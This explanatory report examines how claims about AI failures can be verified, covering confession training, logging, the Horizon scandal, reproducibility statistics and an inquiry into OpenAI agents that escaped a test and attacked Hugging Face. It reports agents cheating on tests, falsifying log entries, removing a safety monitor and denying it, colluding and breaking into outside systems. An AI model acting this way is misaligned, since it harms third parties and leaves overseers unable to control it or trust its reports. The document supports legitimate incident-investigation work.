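OpenAI tried to avoid this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). After its normal answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking had to write a separate report on which instructions applied, whether it had followed them and where it was unsure. The training rewarded this confession only for honesty, and an admission did not reduce the reward for the original answer. In one example, the model could not make a program run as fast as the task required, so it tampered with the timer and then admitted it in its confession.

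Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it did nothing wrong. The share of misbehaviour it confessed to therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 91% if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 56% if it misbehaved in 10%. To interpret a confession, one would also need to know how often the model confesses to things it didn't do.

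The method probably works as well as it does because it mainly asks the model what it did. The instructions and the model's actions are usually still in the context, so the model can compare them. It has much less evidence to use when someone asks why it tampered with the timer. Admissions are also routine in this format, whereas an angry user makes one answer much more likely than another. But the experiment used one specially trained model, and we can infer little from its results about the apology an ordinary chatbot writes when someone accuses it.

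### Claims of finished work

Agents also describe their behaviour without being asked, most often when they report that a task is done. OpenAI published figures on false reports when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, its older model o3 behaved deceptively, for instance by claiming success, about 47% of the time, and GPT-5 did so about 17% of the time. In conversations typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

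The first pair of figures comes from tasks designed to tempt a model into lying, so most users will encounter false reports less often. The second pair is closer to everyday use, but OpenAI looked for deception by having an automated monitor read the model's reasoning, which would have missed any deception that left no sign there. Both models are now old, and newer agents work for much longer without supervision, which gives them more chances to misreport a step that nobody watched.

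AI systems can also misreport damage. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover his database. On 6 October 2026, an OpenAI agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying code and later wrongly denied doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

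## What can logs and repeated runs establish?

Checking the OpenAI agent's denial that it had removed a safety monitor required a record of what it had done, since asking it again might only have produced another denial. A log doesn't depend on memory or on how somebody words a question, but it may omit the step that mattered, and the software that writes it may have bugs. Its keeper may also alter it, lose it or show only part of it.

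### The records an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out which records would help to explain why an agent did harm. The cause may be a flaw in the system, such as bad training data, or something in the situation, such as a web page with malicious instructions. The agent may also have handled the task badly, for instance by overlooking a warning. Investigators need different records to test these possibilities:

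| Kind of record | What it includes | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity log | System prompt and user's messages | What had people told the agent to do? |
| | Web pages, emails and files the agent read | Did something it read mislead it? |
| | Written reasoning | What plan or false assumption came before the harmful step? |
| | Commands and answers, with times | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
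| | Inputs and outputs of filters and other surrounding software | Did something other than the model change a request or hide an error? |
| System documentation | Model version, settings and history of changes | Had the developer recently changed something, and can anyone rerun the case? |
| Tool information | Versions, permissions, errors, and state before and after | Could the agent have done this, and did a tool fail? |

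Users normally have only part of the activity log. When Anthropic altered prompts in June, only a record from the hidden safeguard could have revealed the change.

Ezell and colleagues apply their list to EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot in 2025. Until Microsoft fixed it, an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public information doesn't settle whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised that they came from a stranger and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the prompts that Copilot's software built from it, and the model's written reasoning.

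Even complete records may not be enough to identify the cause of a behaviour. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users excessively. OpenAI had records of every change, but it could only say that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

Developers also delete logs. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. If the 30-day default still applied and covered Keeper's account, Anthropic would have deleted its copy of the engineer's 15 October instruction around 14 November, and only the accuser's record would have remained when Kozloski published his timeline almost two weeks later.

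Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that can do more damage, such as those with access to somebody's bank account, even if nobody has reported a problem. This would help investigators but would also mean storing more of what people type to AI systems, including things they would rather have deleted.

### Making changes detectable

A user can edit a transcript before publishing it, and a developer can edit the copy on its servers. An agent with enough access might do the same, since OpenAI's agents were able to switch off monitoring. Tamper-evident logging doesn't prevent such changes but makes them detectable. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. If one letter of the text changes, so does the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two texts with the same one. The procedure is simple:

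1. When the agent runs a command, the software writes an entry, such as "14:07, delete invoices_2019", and computes its fingerprint.
2. The next entry includes that fingerprint along with its own text, and the software computes a fingerprint of the whole. Every later entry continues the chain in the same way.
3. Once an hour, the software sends the latest fingerprint to somebody outside the organisation.
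4. An investigator who receives the log later recomputes all the fingerprints and compares the result with the outsider's copy.

Each entry in a chained log has a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it. If somebody changes the time in an entry from 14:07 to 14:09, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An outsider needs to keep a copy of the fingerprints, because otherwise the keeper of the log could edit an entry and recompute the whole chain. The American company Surety solved this problem in 1995 by printing fingerprints in the *New York Times*, where it could not change them afterwards.

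This method can't detect an entry that was false from the start. The chain also stays intact if an agent stops the logging before it deletes a file, though regular "still running" entries would reveal the gap. With hourly fingerprints, someone has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed.

Redaction is also a problem, because blacking out a customer's name changes the fingerprint just as a forgery would. The software can avoid this by adding random characters to each part of an entry, computing a separate fingerprint for each part, and chaining those fingerprints. An outsider can then confirm that the visible parts are original without seeing the hidden ones. Such a chain would have made Keeper's four redacted exhibits much more convincing.

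Git, which most software teams use to track changes to their code, chains its history in a similar way. If Keeper uses Git, an old copy held by somebody else could show that nobody rewrote the history in November. It couldn't show that Claude wrote the code, because a co-author credit in Git, like the one in Kozloski's change record, is ordinary text that anyone can type. Anthropic's log of the session would be better evidence of who wrote it.

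### The Horizon scandal

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows how much harm people can do by trusting a computer's record over human witnesses. Most British post offices are run by subpostmasters, self-employed people who had to repay any money missing from their branch. From 1999 the Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall that a subpostmaster couldn't explain, the Post Office often treated the money as stolen and brought a private prosecution.

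According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes the double edged sword of justice* (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted between 1999 and 2015, or over 50 a year. Before Horizon the average was about six a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. An increase this large should have made the Post Office suspicious. The new system may have been catching thieves whom the paper accounts had missed, but it may also have been wrong, and somebody needed to find out before prosecuting hundreds of people.

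One of Horizon's bugs appeared in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The screen froze while the operator was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash, so the operator pressed Enter several times. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch seemed to be missing £24,000. A tamper-evident log would have preserved all four entries, including the three false ones.

Hundreds of subpostmasters denied taking any money. One denial is weak evidence, because a thief would usually deny it too. But the subpostmasters mostly didn't know each other, while the records against them all came from the same system, so the Post Office in effect relied on a single source for hundreds of cases. Like AECL with the Therac-25, the Post Office was the only party that heard from everyone, and many subpostmasters later recalled its helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem.

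In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's errors had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Parliament quashed the convictions by a special law in May 2024 without examining each case, so nobody has established exactly how many of the shortfalls computer errors caused.

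Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office is still contesting three appeals over older systems, two of them involving one called Capture. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had at first said it had no information about Capture. Technical records were missing, so he and others had to piece together how it worked from people who came forward, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a copy of the parliamentary record.

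### The legal presumption in 2026

Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal case to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that it had either been working properly or had no faults that affected the output. In 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, that this was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". After Parliament repealed the section, courts went back to a presumption from older case law, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

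This can go wrong, even though computers get most things right and a defendant may still challenge them. As with the reports in the million-user example, Horizon could have been right about nearly every branch and wrong about most of the people the Post Office prosecuted. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10 out of 10,000 subpostmasters steal in one year, and Horizon wrongly shows a shortfall at 50 of the honest branches. Horizon is then right about 99.5% of branches, but 50 of the 60 shortfalls it shows are false.

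Defendants also had trouble getting the "evidence to the contrary". BCS, the professional body for IT in Britain, said people in cases like Horizon struggled to get system logs and error reports, according to Computer Weekly. A subpostmaster had to prove the system was faulty, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records needed to do so.

According to DIGIT, the government has argued that these miscarriages of justice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. A dishonest prosecutor could indeed have made a false statement under section 69 too. But if the Post Office had needed to show that Horizon worked, defendants would have had a better reason to demand the error reports, and somebody at the Post Office would have had a reason to read them.

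In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed bringing section 69 back. In March they proposed a milder version that would let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. They withdrew both amendments. Lord Arbuthnot, another of the campaigners, had met the minister and thought she preferred to change the rules of court. According to Parallel Parliament, he also told the Lords that she had written in a letter that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has met formal test protocols.

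The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee writes the rules for criminal courts. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members worried about "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to establish in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The concern is fair because nearly every trial now involves phone records, card payments or text messages. The committee approved a narrower proposal, meant to make lawyers comply with existing conditions for computer evidence that involves hearsay, and left ministers to consult the peers about it. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay. The presumption therefore stayed in place after the debates in the Lords and the new rules.

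American rule-makers are undecided too. They have considered a new Rule 707, under which some machine-generated evidence would have to meet the reliability standards for expert witnesses. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules put the proposal off in May for further study (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

Baroness Kidron asked the Lords how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without access to the system, and thought AI would make the problem worse. If a developer produced a log of what its agent had done, an English criminal court would probably start from the presumption that the computer was working correctly. The log might well be accurate, but a defendant who disputed it would need records that only the developer has.

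### Why a failure may not recur

Investigators can test a disputed record of an accounting system by entering the same transactions again. This works less well with an AI system, which may behave differently on the second attempt even if the report was true.

One reason repeated runs can differ is random sampling. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. If the token that begins a delete command has a 2% chance, the agent will usually do something else. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. A number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices, so an investigator who has both settings can repeat more of the original run.

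The model may also have changed. Developers update models, sometimes under the same name, and withdraw old ones. They may have fixed the failure, as with many software bugs that can't be reproduced, or the new version may behave differently for other reasons. In ROGUE-AI, some reported failures recurred only with older or weaker models.

Testers often lack the full context as well. An agent's next step can depend on hours of earlier conversation, the files on the user's computer, its saved notes and replies from other programs. Lemkin's agent deleted the database on the eighth day of his project, so giving a fresh agent only his last message would test a very different situation.

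The least obvious reason that repeated runs can differ is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's answer depends on billions of such sums. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests at that moment can change the order of the sums. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and all the text after it may then be different.

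In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which most gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were the same. Ordinary users can't make this change to a commercial service, so they may get different results even at temperature zero.

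### How many runs are enough

If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every run goes well. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, this term must be at most 0.05, so a tester needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 50% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 95% chance |
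| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 2% | 35 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

The failure in the million-user example affected 10 users. If each user had one session that month, a tester would need about 300,000 runs to have a good chance of seeing the failure. An honest user can therefore report a failure that no reasonable amount of testing would reproduce.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a series of clean runs. If all n runs go well, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which that result would have had a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The upper bound is therefore about 3% after 100 clean runs and 0.3% after 1,000. A failure rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily sessions.

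Clean runs are stronger evidence against a report when the reported failure is supposed to happen often. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1/3 chance that a reported failure is real, and that if real it occurs in 2% of runs. Ten clean runs have a likelihood ratio of 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, so the probability falls only to 29%. After 149 clean runs, it is about 2%. But if the user claimed that the failure occurs in half of runs, ten clean runs would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.001 and practically refute the claim.

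Even a million clean runs establish little if the test leaves out the condition that triggers the failure, as AECL's slow typing did. The runs must also be independent. Running the same prompt 149 times with the same seed may establish little more than running it once.

A full transcript can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to reproduce a failure. Suppose an agent gets into a confusing situation in 4% of runs and deletes the user's files in half of those. The overall failure rate is 2%, so a tester who starts from the beginning needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion. A tester who can restore the conversation and files from just before the deletion has a 97% chance of seeing one within five runs. These shorter tests show how likely the agent is to fail once it is in that situation, but not how often it gets there. The tester still needs a matched control to learn what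 caused the failure.

### A screenshot, a transcript and a failed reproduction

A screenshot proves very little by itself, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before taking one. If it is genuine, it shows that the AI system produced those words at least once. It doesn't show what came before them, whether any action they describe took place, or how often the system produces such output. One failure in one run would suggest a high failure rate if the user had planned to post the result either way, but people mostly post failures.

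A full, unaltered transcript can establish what the user asked, which commands the agent sent and what the tools returned. It can show that a user's report left out an instruction, or that an agent claimed to have run tests it never ran. It can largely settle what happened and narrow down the cause, but the motive usually remains uncertain because the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model.

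A failed reproduction shows at most that the failure is uncommon under the test conditions, and a few runs are weak evidence even of that. After three runs without the failure, its rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). A developer who replies "we could not reproduce this" should also publish the number of runs, the model version and how much of the user's context the test included, because readers need these details to judge whether the reply is evidence against the report.

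## What did outside investigators add to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had logs of what the agents did. Within six weeks, Hugging Face, OpenAI and three outside researchers had given public accounts of the attack, which conflict in some places.

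The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The agent proves that it got in by submitting a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

### From Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's talk

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion by AI agents that reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, because the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests. It could tell what the agents had done on its servers, but not whose they were. It suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight one, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.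 Hugging Face was right about the event, but neither of its guesses about the model fitted, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the attack to its model GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Both were running with reduced safeguards so that the test would measure the most they could do. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to ExploitGym. It had connected its agents with the attack only the day before, so it had had little time to look for evidence of any other motive.

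OpenAI left this text online and added dated updates above it, which makes the changes easy to follow. On 28 July it said that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it never meant to release, and that no model due for release had taken part in the break-in. It also disclosed that the agents had got into four accounts on other services.

Hugging Face published a longer timeline on 27 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's description of its evidence, which consisted of about 17,600 actions recovered from the agents' logs on an outside server they had used. The security firm HiddenLayer then examined more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories, which it describes in *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*. This evidence did not come through OpenAI. It could show what the agents did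 and took, but their written reasoning and most of their messages to each other were on OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI's first statement also claimed that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI gave a fuller account on 5 August in a talk at the security conference Black Hat. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from the video. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether it affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI noticed agents attacking its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found during its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. The earlier claim was therefore accurate about the activity inside OpenAI, but many readers would have taken it to mean that OpenAI had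 caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself.

The matching credentials are also the best evidence that both companies were investigating the same event. Hugging Face had identified them as stolen before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and OpenAI was very unlikely to produce the same ones by mistake. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

The talk put the start of the events earlier, in May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared software store asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and began to answer and post notes of their own. Only OpenAI could have disclosed this, because the notes were on its internal systems.

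### Two reports on the same day

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's report is the broadest because the company had records of training, security alerts and its own response. It also describes warning signs that OpenAI missed, which the public knows about only because the company admitted them. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents that were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the store. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July,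 and agents were on the open internet again the next day. Axios made the missed signs its headline in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is mainly about the agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most had started looking for ways to cheat because their test task was accidentally impossible. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the group. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack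 as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) presents the figure of 700 as correcting an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. The number was new, but OpenAI had already described the message board in a talk at Black Hat, so anyone who had watched the talk knew many agents were involved.

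Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, including all 11 that seemed most important in coordinating the attack. OpenAI's first statement had credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack, but Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, when activity had already dropped a lot. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed the agents that stopped on 12 July, but they did not find out what it was. If those agents had kept running, Hugging Face might have faced a much larger attack for another day.

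### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The accounts give different reasons for the attack:

| Date | Account | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI's first statement | To get solutions to the test |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's timeline | To cheat on the test, where Hugging Face might host the solutions |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | To find or steal solutions |
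| 26 August | METR and Redwood | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked |

Before 26 August, OpenAI, Hugging Face and HiddenLayer seemed to agree that the goal of the attack was to obtain the solution. This agreement may be partly due to OpenAI's first statement, because Hugging Face published its timeline six days after OpenAI's explanation, and HiddenLayer wrote its analysis as a companion to that timeline. Hugging Face also called its view an inference, in a passage that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

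The agents already had the answers, which gave Wijk and colleagues a strong reason to doubt the explanation. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the correct one for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have got full marks on 9 July, two days before they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

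An agent that knew this would have had no reason to steal an answer key. Records of other agents' attempts could still be useful, because they might show how the scorer made decisions. The agents copied private files from CyberGym, a similar test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, which fits either motive. The 700 agents may not all have had the same motive. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's servers might run the programs it was supposed to break into, so that it could swap them for easier ones.

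The investigators' account seems better supported because it explains why the agents continued after they had the flags. It also draws on the agents' messages, not just their reasoning. A model can leave an influence out of its written reasoning, but hundreds of agents can hardly divide up a job without telling each other what it is for. OpenAI had the same records and did not explain why it read them differently. The disagreement affects which safeguards would work. If the agents were seeking solutions, OpenAI could reduce the danger by keeping solutions out of reach. This would not stop agents that already have the answer and are trying to fool whoever checks their work.

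The two reports also give different impressions of how many tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% were. If so, at least 30% should be unsolved, but OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The gap may exist because models "solved" some impossible tasks by getting the flag in another way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

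### How the inquiry worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had received and whether they had tried to hide their actions. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together.

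OpenAI had planned only the first visit. For that visit and the next, it supplied about 285 transcripts, though about 1,200 agents had used the message board. It had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so they were a poor guide to how many agents had joined the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not those agents had attacked anyone. The two sets overlap and contain about 1,300 transcripts in all. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit.

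The other main source was a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and the investigators pieced them together into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts had gaps, so an agent's transcript could be missing the step in which it posted a message. A sample of 100 gives only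 a rough estimate. If the investigators had found 92 of the messages, for example, the true share could be from about 85% to 96%.

This check also helps test OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, which outsiders would normally have to take on trust. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of its worst-behaved agents, their messages would still have been on the board with no matching author. To hide an agent that posted there, OpenAI would have had to remove its messages from the board too. The check can't find agents that communicated only through other channels. The investigators knew that such channels existed, but their scans suggested that agents used them much less.

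The board may not have been intact when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because a day earlier agents had gained enough access to delete or edit messages. The investigators thought this was unlikely to have changed much, since they had seen agents try to alter messages but never succeed.

About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries, but OpenAI reported that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Either the two reports describe different logs or one is mistaken.

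### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI set the scope as 26 June to 13 July, choosing the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. This is a sensible limit for a report on Hugging Face, but it excludes 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw only one from before 6 July. In it, an agent discovers a message board that others are already using, so the first steps towards cooperation had happened earlier.

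The inquiry also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had responded. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of these matters. OpenAI says that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. These statements are plausible and not very flattering to OpenAI. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is harder to accept without a check, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

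The investigators also couldn't question the research model or run experiments on it. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack and said that its own researchers had no access either. The team could read what the agents wrote, but it couldn't change one condition and see whether they still attacked. Its finding that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat is therefore based on reading transcripts rather than on a controlled comparison.

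Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about \$400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

Wijk and colleagues report that one analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it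 suggested that the first analysis agent might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

The investigators found no case in which Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. If Sol was lenient, the agents may have been more deceptive than the report suggests. Sol may also have made their teamwork look more impressive than it was. A second model could have reread a sample of the transcripts. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 on its own logs of the attack, and OpenAI could have run that model on its own servers without sending the transcripts outside the company. GLM-5.2 might have made some of the same errors as Sol, but it had not taken part in the attack.

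OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The team's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to appear word for word, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI also suggested changes, and the investigators made some edits to emphasis and tone in response.

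The two reports of 26 August are not fully independent either. OpenAI acknowledges that the inquiry informed its own analysis, and Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the break-in from OpenAI and Hugging Face. For example, both reports put the first file theft from Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 on 11 July, but both depend on OpenAI's records. The reports' disagreements are more informative. OpenAI describes the attack in its report as an attempt to steal solutions, but it let the investigators publish evidence that this was not the main aim. If OpenAI had used its redaction rights to protect its own account, that finding would have been an obvious one to remove.

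### The dispute over independence

Critics objected that three people and six days were far too little for an event of this size. Some thought that OpenAI had kept the most alarming part, the takeover of its own systems, out of the inquiry. Others pointed out that a model involved in the attack is a poor choice to analyse it, and that the method would fail completely if AI systems were deliberately covering for each other. One argued that the team should have withdrawn publicly once it was clear that the agents had begun cooperating before the period its transcripts covered.

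The harshest criticism was that the inquiry was not independent. OpenAI chose the scope, supplied the data, paid for the computing and could redact the text. It can decline to invite METR or Redwood next time. On this view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny, and only an investigator with a legal right of access, like the NTSB after a plane crash, could provide that scrutiny.

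METR took no payment for the investigation apart from computing credits. Wijk and colleagues admit that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions. They say OpenAI brought them in voluntarily, answered their questions openly and gave them more data when they asked, and they think this sets a strong precedent for later investigations.

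The critics are right that the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill, as the investigators themselves admitted. But the report is more than a restatement of OpenAI's account. The extra visits filled a large gap in the data, and a company with transcripts to hide would have taken a risk by allowing the check on 100 messages. The argument about precedent is harder to settle, because another developer could now offer only the same six days, keep the same right to redact, and point out that METR had praised those terms.

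## How should reports of failures be corroborated?

OpenAI and the investigators from METR and Redwood had to agree on the scope, the data and the rules for publication as they went along. Other fields have had decades to settle such questions. Their practices suggest seven steps for checking a report that an AI system failed:

1. Preserve the records.
2. Separate the claims about the event, the cause and the motive.
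3. Trace the report to its origin.
4. Grade the source and the content separately.
5. Look for evidence that the source could not have shaped.
6. Rerun the case against a matched control.
7. Publish the result, including what remains unknown.

A journalist or a careful user can do most of the first four in a day or two, but the fifth and sixth usually need help from the developer.

### Preserving the records

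In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely, but investigators never heard what the pilots had said during the emergency, because the cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time. Congress has since passed a law to extend the recording time to 25 hours.

Developers eventually delete the logs of AI sessions, so whoever receives a report should ask the user and the developer to save their logs, settings and files before anyone argues about blame. A developer's quick fix can also destroy evidence, for instance if it rewrites the system prompt that caused the failure. After a serious incident, Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires a provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.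 If an agent is still deleting files, somebody should first stop it and save a copy of its state.

### Separating the claims

Anthropic's account of hacking by its own models shows why the claims need to be separated. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

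Within a few months, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a later assessment, but not its account of the break-ins. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on Claude's word alone.

The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action is not enough to show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes, and that researchers who looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. But in Anthropic's case the benign explanation came before the worrying one, so it would be a mistake to assume either a benign or a harmful motive before an investigation.

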